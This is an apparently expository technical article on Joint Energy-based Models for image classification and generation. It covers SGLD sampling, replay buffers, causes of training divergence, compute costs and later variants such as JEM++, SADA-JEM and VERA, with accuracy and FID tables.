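$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)} = \frac{\exp f(x)[y] / Z}{\sum_{y'} \exp f(x)[y'] / Z} = \frac{\exp f(x)[y]}{\sum_{y'} \exp f(x)[y']}$$

Z cancels, leaving the usual softmax. The new reading changes neither the network nor its predictions.

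Suppose a two-class network gives the logits (2, 0) for input A and (12, 10) for input B. For A, the probability of the first class is e²/(e² + e⁰) = 7.39/8.39 = 0.88. For B, every exponential is e¹⁰ times larger, but the factor cancels and the probability is again 0.88. The log-sum-exp of the logits does change, from LSE(A) = log 8.39 = 2.13 to LSE(B) = 12.13. The network therefore assigns B a density e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times that of A, although it gives both the same class probabilities.

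### The freedom that softmax ignores

More generally, adding any function c(x) to all the logits of x multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp c(x). This leaves p(y|x) the same but changes log p(x) by c(x) minus the change in log Z. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the differences between logits, so it does not constrain c(x) directly. The density read from an ordinary classifier is therefore largely a by-product of its architecture and starting weights.

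A JEM uses this freedom to fit the data. If q(x) is the true density of the inputs, then adding c(x) = log q(x) − LSE(x) to every logit makes the new log-sum-exp equal to log q(x), so the model's density becomes q(x). The predictions don't change, so a flexible enough network could model the inputs perfectly without becoming a better or worse classifier.

This limits the argument for hybrid training in the same way as Minka's separate parameters do. Although the density and the classifier in a JEM share every weight, the generative term need not affect p(y|x) if the network has unlimited flexibility. If the term does change the predictions, the cause is the network's limited capacity or the path that training takes.

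### The gradient of the likelihood

Training needs the gradient of log p(x) = LSE(x) − log Z with respect to the weights θ. Backpropagation gives the gradient of LSE(x). For the other part, Song and Kingma derive a standard identity, which in terms of the log-sum-exp reads

$$\nabla_\theta \log Z = \frac{1}{Z}\int \nabla_\theta \exp(\text{LSE}(x'))\, dx' = \int \frac{\exp(\text{LSE}(x'))}{Z}\, \nabla_\theta \text{LSE}(x')\, dx' = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\big[\nabla_\theta \text{LSE}(x')\big]$$

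The derivative of an exponential contains the same exponential, and dividing it by Z gives the model's own density. The intractable integral thus becomes an average over samples from the model, and

$$\nabla_\theta \log p(x) = \nabla_\theta \text{LSE}(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\big[\nabla_\theta \text{LSE}(x')\big]$$

A training step lowers the energy of real inputs and raises the energy of the model's samples. Suppose A and B from the example are the only possible inputs and each makes up half of the data. The model gives A a probability of 0.00005 and B a probability of 0.99995. Averaged over the data, the gradient is 0.5 − 0.00005 with respect to LSE(A) and 0.5 − 0.99995 with respect to LSE(B). Training therefore raises LSE(A) and lowers LSE(B) by equal amounts until both inputs have probability one half, where the gradient is zero.

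This gradient pushes each of an input's logits in proportion to that class's probability, because the derivative of LSE(x) with respect to the logit of class y is p(y|x). For input A, the upward pushes on the two logits are 0.88 and 0.12. If the logits could move independently, the generative term would widen the gap between them on real images, making the classifier more confident there, and narrow the gap on the model's samples. A network could fit the density by shifting all of an input's logits equally, but gradient descent does not do this.

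If the first class is the correct label for A, the log p(y|x) term adds 0.12 to the gradient for the first logit and −0.12 to the gradient for the second, giving a total of (1, 0). This agrees with the joint formula, log p(x,y) = f(x)[y] − log Z, where the only logit at the real input is that of the correct class.

### Sampling with SGLD

To sample from p(x), Grathwohl and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts from some image x₀ and repeatedly moves the pixels towards higher density while adding random noise:

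$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{\alpha}{2} \nabla_x \text{LSE}(x_k) + \epsilon_k, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \alpha)$$

Z does not depend on x, so it drops out of the gradient. Without the noise, the procedure would climb to the nearest peak of the density. The noise spreads the samples around the peaks in proportion to the density.

Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, designed the method to sample a model's parameters rather than its inputs. "Stochastic" refers to estimating the gradient from small random batches of data, whereas a JEM computes the gradient for an image exactly. Their convergence guarantee requires the variance of the noise to equal the step size α, and α to shrink towards zero slowly enough that the sum of the step sizes is infinite.

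JEM training meets neither condition. Grathwohl and colleagues explain that when the step size is large enough for the gradient to be informative, the correct amount of noise overwhelms the gradient. They set α = 2, which multiplies the gradient by 1, and use noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The theoretically correct standard deviation is √2 ≈ 1.41, which would destroy an image whose pixel values run from −1 to 1.

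For noise with variance 0.01² = 0.0001, the correct gradient multiplier is 0.00005, but the actual multiplier is 20,000 times as large. If the steps were small enough for the theory to apply, the sampler would be drawing from a density proportional to exp(20,000 × LSE(x)) instead of exp(LSE(x)). Both densities have their peaks in the same places, but the first is far more concentrated around them.

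The trained energies are consistent with this. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation*, replicated JEM with the same multiplier and noise. At one checkpoint, the mean log-sum-exp was 0.259 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.205 for house numbers. If these values are read directly as log-densities, a typical CIFAR-10 image is only about 6% more probable than a typical house number under a model trained on CIFAR-10. Multiplied by 20,000, the same gap is about 1,080 nats. The log-sum-exp can therefore rank images, but it is a poor measure of how much more probable one image is than another.

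### The replay buffer

Chains that start from random noise need many steps to produce anything like an image. Contrastive divergence, an older method, starts each chain from a training example and runs it for only a few steps. Persistent contrastive divergence continues the chain from the previous weight update, on the assumption that the model has changed little since then. Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, extended this idea to a *replay buffer*, which stores many past samples. They start a chain from the buffer 95% of the time. The other chains start from uniform noise, which helps keep the samples varied.

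Grathwohl and colleagues adopt the same proportions with a buffer of 10,000 images. At each draw, a chain has a 5% chance of being replaced by noise, so it lasts 20 draws on average. With 20 steps per draw, the average chain is about 400 steps long, although each weight update runs only 20 of them. In Knopov's replication, which uses batches of 64, each place in the buffer is drawn about five times per pass through the 50,000 training images, so the average chain lasts about four passes. Early in training, the energy function changes a good deal in that time, and the samples have to adjust.

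The buffer saves a lot of computation because each SGLD step takes about as much as one iteration of ordinary classifier training. Grathwohl and colleagues needed at least 80 steps per update when they started every chain afresh, and 20 with the buffer. However, training with the buffer was noticeably less stable.

The buffer is also a biased sample of the model's distribution. On CIFAR-10, samples from young chains almost always looked like frogs and those from old chains like cars. Grathwohl and colleagues suspect a degeneracy that would not occur if all chains had the same length. They also found that the 100 generated images with the highest density were all cars, so one possible explanation is that older chains have had more time to move towards regions of high density.

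### The training algorithm

One update combines these parts as follows, where K now denotes the number of sampling steps:

1. Draw a batch of images x with labels y, scale the pixels to between −1 and 1, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.03.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss, L_clf = −log p(y|x), exactly as for an ordinary classifier.
3. Choose a starting image x̂ for each chain, from the replay buffer with probability 0.95 and from uniform noise with probability 0.05.
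4. Repeat K = 20 times: x̂ ← x̂ + ∇LSE(x̂) + 0.01 × standard Gaussian noise. The gradient is with respect to the pixels, and the weights do not change during these steps.
5. Compute the energy difference, L_gen = LSE(x̂) − LSE(x). Treat x̂ as a fixed image, so that no gradient flows back through the sampling steps.
6. Add the two losses and update the weights with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent.
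7. Put x̂ into the buffer.

The gradient of L_gen is the negative of the two-part likelihood gradient, with samples in place of the exact average. The value of L_gen is not a likelihood and can't show whether the density is improving. In the last stable epochs of Knopov's runs, LSE(x) − LSE(x̂) was about −0.01, which means only that real images and samples had nearly the same energy. In step 5, the pseudocode by Grathwohl and colleagues writes the difference with the opposite sign, which is right for a quantity to maximize, but then adds it to a loss to minimize. Knopov's version has consistent signs.

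Grathwohl and colleagues train for 150 epochs (passes through the training data). They start with a learning rate of 0.0001 and multiply it by 0.3 after epochs 50 and 100.

Both losses have a weight of 1, so nominally λ = 1. At that weight, the flow of Ardizzone and colleagues mislabelled most CIFAR-10 images, while a JEM mislabels about 7%. The SGLD settings may explain much of the difference. If the sampler effectively draws from a density proportional to exp(20,000 × LSE(x)), then the gradient of the energy difference is 1/20,000 of the gradient of that density's log-likelihood. The effective generative weight is then 1/20,000, smaller than the 1/3,072 that gave the flow its best calibration. The equivalence isn't exact, because the steps are too large and the chains too short, but it suggests that a JEM's λ is not comparable with a flow's.

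### Why log p(y|x) + log p(x)

The product rule allows other ways to split log p(x,y), such as log p(x|y) + log p(y). Every split adds up to the same quantity, so the choice would not matter with perfect samples and known constants. But SGLD samples are imperfect, and the split determines which parts of the gradient they distort. Grathwohl and colleagues chose log p(y|x) + log p(x) because its classification term needs no samples, so that term's gradient is unbiased. The distortion in the log p(x) gradient can still affect the classifier through the shared weights.

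Splitting off log p(x|y) creates another problem, because each class then has its own partition function:

$$p(x|y) = \frac{\exp f(x)[y]}{Z_y}, \qquad Z_y = \int \exp f(x')[y]\, dx'$$

Adding a constant to one class's logit for every input multiplies the numerator and Z_y by the same factor, so p(x|y) stays the same, but p(y|x) changes. In the example, adding 3 to the second logit of A turns (2, 0) into (2, 3), and the probability of the second class rises from 0.12 to 0.73. Training only on log p(x|y) therefore does not determine these constants or the balance between the classes.

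Du and Mordatch trained class-conditional energies in this way and got 49.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using the negative energies as logits. In Grathwohl and colleagues' method, the same network reached 92.9% when trained with log p(y|x) + log p(x) and 30.1% when trained with log p(x|y) + log p(y). Ten missing constants would be easy to fit on a few labelled images, so they may not account for the whole drop in accuracy. The approximate samples probably contribute, because the second objective has no exact classification term to counter their errors.

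One can draw the samples for log p(x) by running SGLD on the log-sum-exp of the logits, or by picking a random class, running SGLD on that class's logit, and discarding the label. Grathwohl and colleagues found that the second method gave better-looking images but lower accuracy (91.2% against 92.9%), so they used the first.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and other image sets

The network is a Wide ResNet without *batch normalization*, which rescales activations using the statistics of the current batch. Batch normalization would make an image's energy depend on the other images in the batch. The following table separates the effect of removing it from the effect of the generative term.

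| Test accuracy | Wide ResNet | Without batch normalization | JEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| SVHN | 97.7% | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | – | 74.2% | 72.2% |

On CIFAR-10, removing batch normalization raises the error from 4.2% to 6.4%, which accounts for 2.2 of the 2.9 points between JEM and the ordinary classifier. The generative term adds the other 0.7 points. It adds about zero on SVHN and 2 points on CIFAR-100. Random variation between runs is not much smaller than the 0.7 points on CIFAR-10. Knopov's two replications, which differed only in their random seed, reached 92.88% and 92.45% accuracy at their last saved checkpoints before training diverged. Both used 40 sampling steps per update instead of 20.

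The generative term therefore reduces a JEM's accuracy far less than a flow's, and the drop is small enough that better calibration, detection or robustness could justify it. It is less clear whether batch normalization must be removed. Knopov calls it incompatible with SGLD, while Grathwohl and colleagues report that they later trained joint models with it without trouble.

Grathwohl and colleagues also tested JEM with few labels, where the theory of hybrid models predicts the largest benefit. With only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary classifier reached 78.0% accuracy and JEM 74.9%. When they gave JEM the rest of the training set without labels, its calibration improved but, to their surprise, its accuracy did not. This conflicts with the gains that Ohtsubo and colleagues found on mini-ImageNet and casts doubt on the idea that a better model of the inputs automatically helps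 the classifier.

### Image quality

The table below shows the CIFAR-10 accuracy and FID that Grathwohl and colleagues report. SNGAN is a generative adversarial network trained only to produce images.

| Model | Accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Residual Flow | 70.3% | 46.4 |
| Glow | 67.6% | 48.9 |
| Du and Mordatch's EBM | 49.1% | 37.9 |
| JEM, trained on log p(x\|y) | 30.1% | 61.8 |
| JEM | 92.9% | 38.4 |
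| Wide ResNet | 95.8% | – |
| SNGAN | – | 25.5 |

JEM classifies far more accurately than the other models that also generate images. Its FID is close to that of Du and Mordatch's EBM but much worse than SNGAN's.

The FID comparisons are less reliable than the accuracies because different papers used different code. The table's figure for Glow comes from an earlier paper. Glow scored 107 with the implementation that gave JEM 38.4, so JEM's advantage over Glow may be larger than the table suggests. But Grathwohl and colleagues calculated their scores from only the 10% of samples with the highest p(y|x), which makes JEM's samples look better than they are on average. The selected samples tend to show clear, centred objects.

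Knopov evaluated all 10,000 images in the buffer and got FIDs of 44.46 and 45.02. He suggests that his shorter training may partly explain the gap from 38.4, but the lack of selection could also contribute. New samples from one of his models were worse, with an FID of 52.89 after 1,000 steps from uniform noise, against 44.46 for the same model's buffer. Grathwohl and colleagues had treated the two kinds of sample as equivalent. Part of the reported image quality therefore seems to come from chains that developed alongside the network during training, so a user who samples from the finished model should expect worse images.

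Later work has improved on both accuracy and FID. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists a successor with 96.03% accuracy, better than the original Wide ResNet, and an FID of 17.38, better than SNGAN. The evidence still comes almost entirely from images, as *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* notes.

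## Why energy-based training diverges and what it costs

Grathwohl and colleagues write that JEM training on CIFAR-10 regularly diverged and that they had to restart their models. When a run *diverges*, the energies of real images and samples move far apart, and the network suddenly loses its accuracy. Yang and Ji (2021), in *JEM++*, found that the official code regularly diverged before epoch 60, and Piland, Sweet and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Generative Energy Based Models*, completed only about half of their JEM runs. In tests for *M-EBM* (2023), which can use as few as two sampling steps, other energy-based models always diverged before epoch 100.

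### A loss with no lower limit

The cross-entropy part of the JEM loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient fades as the network learns to label the training images correctly. The generative part, L_gen = LSE(x̂) − LSE(x), compares a sample x̂ with a real image x and has no lower bound. Lowering LSE(x̂) by 1 reduces the loss by 1 however far apart the two energies already are, so the network can keep reducing the loss by making its logits more extreme. Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications*, suspect that this causes the instability.

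Exact sampling would keep the energies of samples and real images close. If an update pushed the energy of the current samples far above that of real images, an exact sampler would draw its next samples from the regions where the energy is now low, and the gap would close. In practice, the sampler runs for only a few steps and may not reach those regions.

*On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues, 2019) studies this balance in models without a classifier. When real images have lower energy than the samples, an update pushes the two energies further apart, which the paper calls an *expansion*. When the samples have lower energy, the update brings the energies together, which it calls a *contraction*. Expansions tend to make the energy surface steeper. The sampler then moves further at each step and reaches lower energies,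 so a contraction usually follows and flattens the surface again.

In stable training, expansions and contractions alternate every few updates. Training fails when either continues unchecked. Repeated contractions flatten the energy surface until every image has the same energy. Repeated expansions make the surface steeper, sending the energy of real images towards −∞ and that of samples towards +∞.

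### Why the samples are biased

JEM's sampler doesn't meet the conditions under which Langevin sampling is exact, because it takes only 20 steps of fixed size and adds far too little noise for that size. Song and Kingma note that cutting chains short like this gives biased gradients.

In the JEM buffer, young chains tend to look like frogs and old ones like cars. The distribution of a converged chain no longer depends on how long it has run, so these chains are far from converging. The second term of the likelihood gradient should be an average over the model's density, but it is instead an average over images from unconverged chains of various ages.

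Nijkamp and colleagues estimated that, with properly matched noise, chains that start from noise need about 20,000 steps per update, and chains that continue from earlier updates need 500. Their noise had a standard deviation of 0.015, for 32 × 32 images with pixel values from −1 to 1. JEM's 0.01 is close to this, and the mismatch between its noise and its step size roughly amounts to sampling a far more concentrated version of the density. By this standard, JEM's more serious shortfall is its number of steps, which is 1/25 of the 500 needed for continuing chains.

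However, Nijkamp and colleagues also trained models stably with short chains of 100 steps from random noise, and these models produced realistic images. When the researchers ran the sampler for much longer after training, the images became oversaturated and had far lower energy than any real photograph, so the model gave most of its probability to pictures unlike its training data. Biased samples therefore distort the learned density even when training is stable, and a hybrid model needs that density to recognize unfamiliar inputs.

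JEM training seems harder to stabilize. Even when they ran chains from noise for 80 steps per update, Grathwohl and colleagues saw their models diverge late in training. They suggest that combining the energy-based gradient with another objective, here the classification loss, makes training less stable.

### From one abnormal sample to collapse

Grathwohl and colleagues connect the divergence to the replay buffer. Occasionally a batch includes a buffered sample with far higher energy than the other examples, and even higher energy than random noise. Its gradient with respect to the weights is orders of magnitude larger than theirs, and the model diverges.

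The last layer shows why an abnormal energy comes with an abnormal gradient. It multiplies a feature vector h by a weight matrix W to give the logits. LSE(x̂) is at least as large as the largest logit, so a very high energy requires every logit to be very negative. With W fixed, that requires a very large h. The gradient of a logit with respect to its row of W is h itself, so the gradient is very large too. Batch normalization would help keep the features in a normal range, but the JEM network does not have it.

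It is less clear how a sample reaches such a high energy, since each SGLD step should lower it. One possibility is that the network changes while the sample is in the buffer. With 10,000 stored images and batches of 64, about 156 updates pass between draws of the same image, and its energy may rise in that time.

Another possibility is that the sampler overshoots. The one-dimensional energy E(x) = cx²/2 has gradient cx, and JEM's gradient multiplier is 1, so without noise each step replaces x with (1 − c)x. If c = 0.5, x halves at every step and the chain settles at the minimum. If c = 3, x doubles in magnitude and changes sign at every step, so the energy quadruples. A fixed step size is therefore safe only while the energy surface is not too sharply curved. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (Yang, Su and Ji, 2022) found that JEM training ends at extremely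 sharp points of this surface, which makes overshooting plausible.

Yang and Ji saw samples with extreme pixel values when their models diverged, which overshooting would also produce. But models can diverge without extreme pixel values. Knopov clipped every pixel to between −1 and 1 after each sampling step, and his models still diverged.

Adam spreads the effect of an abnormal sample over many updates. It divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so with its usual settings, even an enormous gradient moves a weight by only about 0.1/√0.001 ≈ 3 times the learning rate in one update. But momentum repeats the move at 90% of its previous size in each later update, for a total of about 30 times the learning rate. One abnormal image therefore largely determines the direction in which the whole network changes for the next twenty or so updates.

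### What helped and what did not

Grathwohl and colleagues tried limiting the size of the gradient, limiting the energies, ignoring examples with atypical energies, and many other heuristics. None of them stabilized training without harming either classification or image generation. This may be because such measures limit an abnormal sample's effect on one update but leave it in the buffer, where a later batch can draw it again.

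Lowering the learning rate and adding sampling steps both consistently helped a model that had diverged, but they also slow down learning. Grathwohl and colleagues usually restarted from a saved checkpoint with a different random seed. This worked less well late in training, so they raised the number of steps from 20 to 40. The published setting of 20 steps therefore doesn't fully describe how they trained their models. The results also come from runs that finished, sometimes after several attempts, and may not be typical of a single uninterrupted run.

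The buffer saves sampling steps but makes training less stable. It also adds two settings, its size and the rate at which chains restart from noise. Both affected stability, and Grathwohl and colleagues found no general recipe for choosing them. They recommend starting every chain from noise if there is enough compute to run enough sampling steps.

Settings that work for one task may not work for another. Grathwohl and colleagues found that their sampler settings worked well across image sets and architectures, but Sustek and colleagues could not train a JEM to classify speech sounds without modifying the method. They also observed that the best sampler settings change during training, so fixed values can eventually stop producing reasonable samples.

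### A replication in which every run diverged

Knopov's replication tests how a JEM behaves when nobody intervenes during training. He trained two models with SGLD and two with an alternative sampler, using the same two random seeds for each sampler. He took 40 sampling steps per update from the first epoch, the setting Grathwohl and colleagues had used to rescue late runs. He did not clip gradients, but his code skipped any batch whose loss exceeded 10,000 in absolute value and ended a run if it skipped more than half of the batches in an epoch.

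All four runs diverged before reaching the 150 epochs of the original schedule. The two SGLD runs diverged at epochs 116 and 122, and the two with the alternative sampler at epochs 132 and 115. Until then, training looked normal, with accuracy close to the original JEM's and a somewhat worse FID. The table compares normal training with the epoch of collapse, using collapse figures from the two runs, one with each sampler, that recorded that epoch before stopping.

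| Quantity | Stable training | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Mean LSE of real images | about 0.3 | −0.6 and −1.0 |
| Mean LSE of samples | about 0.3 | −37.4 and −38.2 |
| LSE of real images minus LSE of samples | about −0.01 | 36 to 38 |
| Largest gradient norm in an epoch | 13.4 (median), 31.8 (maximum) | 75,000 and 84,100 |
| Test accuracy | above 90% after about epoch 50 | 12% to 24% |

The stable gradient norms exclude the first epoch of each run, when the norm briefly reached about 1,000. The collapse figures probably understate the problem because they exclude skipped batches. In one SGLD run, the loss rose sharply on 551 of the 781 batches in the final epoch.

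During the collapse, L_gen falls from about 0.01 to about −37, which looks like an improvement if L_gen is the only measure. A long series of expansions would produce this too, but here only the samples' energies diverged. The real images' LSE fell by about 1 and the samples' by almost 40, which suggests that the collapse began in the sampler or its buffer. Knopov calls this only an association, and he did not keep the batch-by-batch records that would identify the sample responsible.

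All four runs diverged after epoch 100, when the learning rate had already dropped to its final value of 0.000009. A lower rate may delay divergence, but this schedule did not prevent it. The extra sampling steps may also have delayed it, since Yang and Ji's runs with 20 steps regularly failed before epoch 60. However, the two implementations differ in other ways. Knopov ended each run when it collapsed, so his results don't rule out reaching epoch 150 by restarting from checkpoints, as Grathwohl and colleagues did.

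### Why the alternative sampler made little difference

The alternative was a *predictor-corrector* sampler, a method from score-based generative models. These models start with heavy noise and reduce it in stages. At each stage, a predictor step moves the sample to the next noise level, and Langevin steps then correct it. The length of the predictor step is proportional to the difference between neighbouring noise levels. A JEM has only one noise level, so its predictor step would have length zero. Knopov replaced it with a noiseless gradient step. His version is in effect SGLD that alternates noisy and noiseless steps, 20 of each per update.

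Such a small change to the sampler was unlikely to have a large effect. Runs with the alternative sampler lasted 4.5 epochs longer on average than those with SGLD, but they differed from each other by 17 epochs. The alternative sampler generated worse images from pure noise, with an FID of 57.8 against 52.9 for SGLD, and neither sampler was consistently better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about samplers that reduce the noise in stages or differ from SGLD in other ways.

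### Counting the cost

An SGLD step takes about as much computation as an iteration of ordinary training because both need a forward and a backward pass. With K steps and one weight update, each JEM training iteration takes roughly K + 1 times the computation of a classifier iteration, or 21 times at K = 20 and 41 times at K = 40. The exact figure is slightly higher because the weight update processes the samples as well as the real images. At K = 20, 150 epochs of JEM training take as much computation as about 3,150 epochs of ordinary training.

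Grathwohl and colleagues say in their abstract that their approach "adds little overhead compared to standard classification training", but later in the paper they write that energy-based training at this scale is orders of magnitude slower than training a classifier. The abstract's claim does hold for the finished model, which has no extra weights and gives both the class probabilities and the energy in one forward pass.

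Measured times vary with the hardware. The table gives the time for 150 epochs. The figures for Yang and Ji and for Knopov are extrapolated from the time per epoch.

| Source | GPU | Steps K | Minutes per epoch | Hours for 150 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grathwohl and colleagues | one, type not given | 20 | 14 | 36 |
| Yang and Ji | Nvidia RTX | 20 | 30 | 75 |
| Piland and colleagues | RTX 3090 | 20 | 34 | 85 |
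| Knopov | A100 | 40 | 14 | 36 |

Training an ordinary classifier on the same GPU took Piland and colleagues 7.5 hours. JEM training took about 11 times as long, roughly half the ratio expected from the number of steps. Work that doesn't grow with K, such as loading images, may account for some of the difference.

Failed runs add to the training time. If half of all runs fail, each finished model comes with one failed run on average. If failures happen halfway through, a finished model takes 85 + 42.5 ≈ 128 hours, or 17 times as long as the classifier. Even without failures, one could train 11 ordinary classifiers in the time it takes to train one JEM, and average their predictions.

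The compute required also limits what researchers can learn about the method. Knopov's runs took 27 to 31 hours each on an A100, and there were too few to show whether the two samplers perform equally well. He estimates that establishing that their average detection scores agree to within 0.01 AUROC would take about 12 runs per sampler, or about 680 A100-hours in total. Halving the margin to 0.005 would take 45 runs per sampler, or about 2,500 hours. These estimates are rough because they rely on the variation between only two runs per sampler, but they suggest that a small difference between two published JEMs, each trained once, may be due to chance.

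In *No MCMC for me*, Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues (2020) described existing methods for training energy-based models as computationally demanding and unstable, and replaced the sampling chains with a second network that generates samples. Chang Ortega and colleagues, who still used SGLD in 2026, list heavy computation and the need for careful stabilization among their study's limitations.

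## Methods that stabilize or replace the sampler

SGLD chains use most of the compute in training a JEM, and errors in them seem to cause most of its failures. Some later methods keep the chains but make them shorter and more stable. Others drop the chains and compare real images with the output of a second network, with other real images, or with noisy copies of the same images.

### JEM++: cheaper steps and better starting points

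Yang and Ji changed three parts of the sampling loop in JEM++. One change limits how far a sample can move in each step, which helps prevent overshooting where the energy surface is steep.

Second, they reduce the computation per step. Backpropagation to the pixels reaches the network's first layer last, so the sampler can compute the gradient at that layer's output once, hold it fixed, and update the pixels several times while recomputing only the first layer. The setting M is the number of full passes through the network. However, the extra updates use a slightly outdated gradient.

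Third, JEM++ starts new chains from images drawn from a simple distribution fitted to the training data, instead of from uniform noise. Yang and Ji call this *informative initialization*. Yang and colleagues, who reused it, say it allows the network to keep batch normalization. This is probably because samples and real images then have more similar statistics.

On CIFAR-10 with M = 20, JEM++ reaches 94.1% accuracy, against 92.9% for the original JEM, but its FID of 38.0 is almost the same as JEM's 38.4. With M = 5, accuracy falls to 91.1% and training regularly diverges. Batch normalization could explain the whole gain in accuracy, since removing it lowered the ordinary Wide ResNet's accuracy by 2.2 points. An ordinary classifier with batch normalization reaches 96.2% in the same comparison, so the generative term lowers JEM++'s accuracy by 2.1 points, three times the drop for the original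 JEM.

### SADA-JEM: a different optimizer and unaltered images

SADA-JEM builds on JEM++. Because JEM training ends at very sharp points of the energy surface, Yang and colleagues trained with *sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM), which favours weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Each update computes the gradient g at the current weights θ, moves a distance ρ uphill to θ + ρg/‖g‖, computes the gradient there, and applies that second gradient to θ. Where the loss has curvature c along this direction, the uphill step changes the gradient by about cρ, so it matters most in narrow valleys and tends to push the weights out of them.

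SAM needs two gradients per weight update but adds no computation to the sampling, so an iteration with K sampling steps takes about K + 2 passes instead of K + 1. SADA-JEM trains stably with K = 5, or about 7 passes per iteration, compared with 21 for the original JEM at K = 20.

The other change is to data augmentation. Classifiers usually train on randomly flipped, cropped and padded copies of each image, and JEM used the same copies for both terms of its loss. It therefore learned the density of altered images, and its samples showed cropping and padding effects. SADA-JEM loads two batches, an augmented one for log p(y|x) and an unaltered one for log p(x). The table shows what each change contributes on CIFAR-10 with K or M equal to 10.

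| Configuration | Accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| JEM | 89.5% | 36.2 |
| JEM with SAM | 90.1% | 35.0 |
| JEM++ | 93.5% | 37.1 |
| JEM++ with SAM | 94.1% | 36.6 |
| JEM++ without augmentation in the density term | 93.6% | 12.9 |
| SADA-JEM (both changes) | 96.0% | 11.4 |

Removing augmentation cuts the FID from 37.1 to 12.9 and barely affects accuracy. Much of the poor image quality of earlier JEMs therefore seems to have come from training on augmented images. FID compares samples with unaltered photographs, so even a perfect model of padded images would score badly.

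The accuracy gain is harder to attribute. SAM alone adds 0.6 points to JEM++ and unaltered images add 0.1, but the two together add 2.5. Yang and colleagues mention that only the full method was stable enough for a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly, and that this schedule gave much better accuracy. If the combined result used that schedule, the ablation does not isolate the effect of SAM. Accuracy also depends somewhat on ρ, with 96.0% at ρ = 0.2 and 91.9% at ρ = 0.8.

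SADA-JEM's sampler adds no noise, so its chains only climb the log-sum-exp. As the number of sampling steps K rises from 5 to 10 to 20, accuracy rises from 95.5% to 96.0% to 96.1%, but FID worsens from 9.41 to 11.4 to 13.1. Longer chains should give better images if the model's density matched the data. The worsening FID suggests that good image quality depends on stopping the chains early, as with the short chains of Nijkamp and colleagues, whose images became oversaturated when the chains ran longer.

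SADA-JEM makes 39% to 61% more errors, depending on K, than an ordinary classifier trained with SAM, which reaches 97.2% accuracy. At best, SADA-JEM reaches 96.1%, close to the 96.2% of an ordinary classifier trained without SAM. On CIFAR-100 the gap is larger in percentage points, with SADA-JEM at 75.0% to 77.3% and the ordinary classifier with SAM at 83.4%.

### VERA: a generator in place of the chains

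The second network that Grathwohl and colleagues use in *No MCMC for me* is a generator, which turns random numbers into an image in a single pass. Their method, VERA (variational entropy regularized approximate maximum likelihood), relies on an identity for the partition function:

$$\log Z = \max_q \Big( \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\text{LSE}(x)] + H(q) \Big)$$

Here q is any distribution over inputs, and H(q) is its entropy. The quantity in brackets equals log Z minus the KL divergence from q to the model, and that divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

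In the earlier two-input example, LSE(A) = 2.13 and LSE(B) = 12.13, so log Z ≈ 12.13. If q gives each input probability ½, the bracket is 7.13 + 0.69 = 7.82, which is 4.31 too low. Moving nearly all of q's probability to B closes the gap. An imperfect generator therefore underestimates log Z and overestimates the model's likelihood.

Each training step updates the energy network to raise the log-sum-exp of real images and lower that of generated ones, with a small penalty on steep gradients. It then updates the generator to produce images with a higher log-sum-exp while keeping the entropy of its outputs high. Without the entropy term, the ideal generator would produce only the most probable image.

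The entropy of VERA's generator is hard to compute. An earlier method estimated the entropy's gradient with 28 sequential gradient computations per iteration, which would bring back the slow computation that VERA is meant to avoid. VERA instead uses 20 weighted random draws near the latent vector that produced each image, which it can process in parallel. The weights are very uneven, so the estimate is noisy. On CIFAR-10, the 20 draws were worth only about 1.3 equally weighted ones.

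To test the learned density, Grathwohl and colleagues trained a small flow on MNIST as if its partition function were unknown, then computed its exact average log-likelihood. Training by ordinary maximum likelihood gave −791, VERA gave −1,138, and persistent chains, the method behind JEM's replay buffer, gave −4,207. The chains' samples looked like digits, but exact samples from the same model did not, so SGLD samples can look convincing even when the learned density is badly wrong.

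VERA probably loses some of this advantage when it trains joint models. With an entropy weight of 1, the generator can collapse into producing noise, so Grathwohl and colleagues reduced the weight to 0.0001. This is equivalent to training the generator to match a density proportional to exp(10,000 × LSE(x)). JEM's mismatched noise has a similar effect, with a factor of 20,000.

None of the VERA models diverged, while the official JEM code needed several restarts and four times as many sampling steps to complete 200 epochs. On CIFAR-10, VERA also trained 2.8 times as fast as JEM did with its default settings. Piland and colleagues found that JEM took about 11 times as long to train as a classifier, so VERA might still take around four times as long as a classifier.

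However, VERA needs a second network with its own learning rate, and its accuracy depends heavily on the generative weight. Grathwohl and colleagues multiply log p(y|x) by 100 or 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.01 or 1. The table includes CIFAR-100 image scores that Yang and colleagues obtained by running the official code.

| | VERA, λ = 0.01 | VERA, λ = 1 | JEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 93.2% | 76.1% | 92.9% |
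| CIFAR-10 FID | 30.5 | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy | 72.2% | 48.7% | 72.2% |
| CIFAR-100 FID | 29.5 | 25.1 | 38.1 |

On CIFAR-100, raising λ from 0.01 to 1 lowers accuracy by 23.5 points and improves FID by only 4.4. JEM also trains with a nominal λ of 1 but keeps its accuracy. Both methods sharpen the density by a similar factor, so that factor alone can't explain why JEM tolerates a λ of 1, and the source of the samples must matter too.

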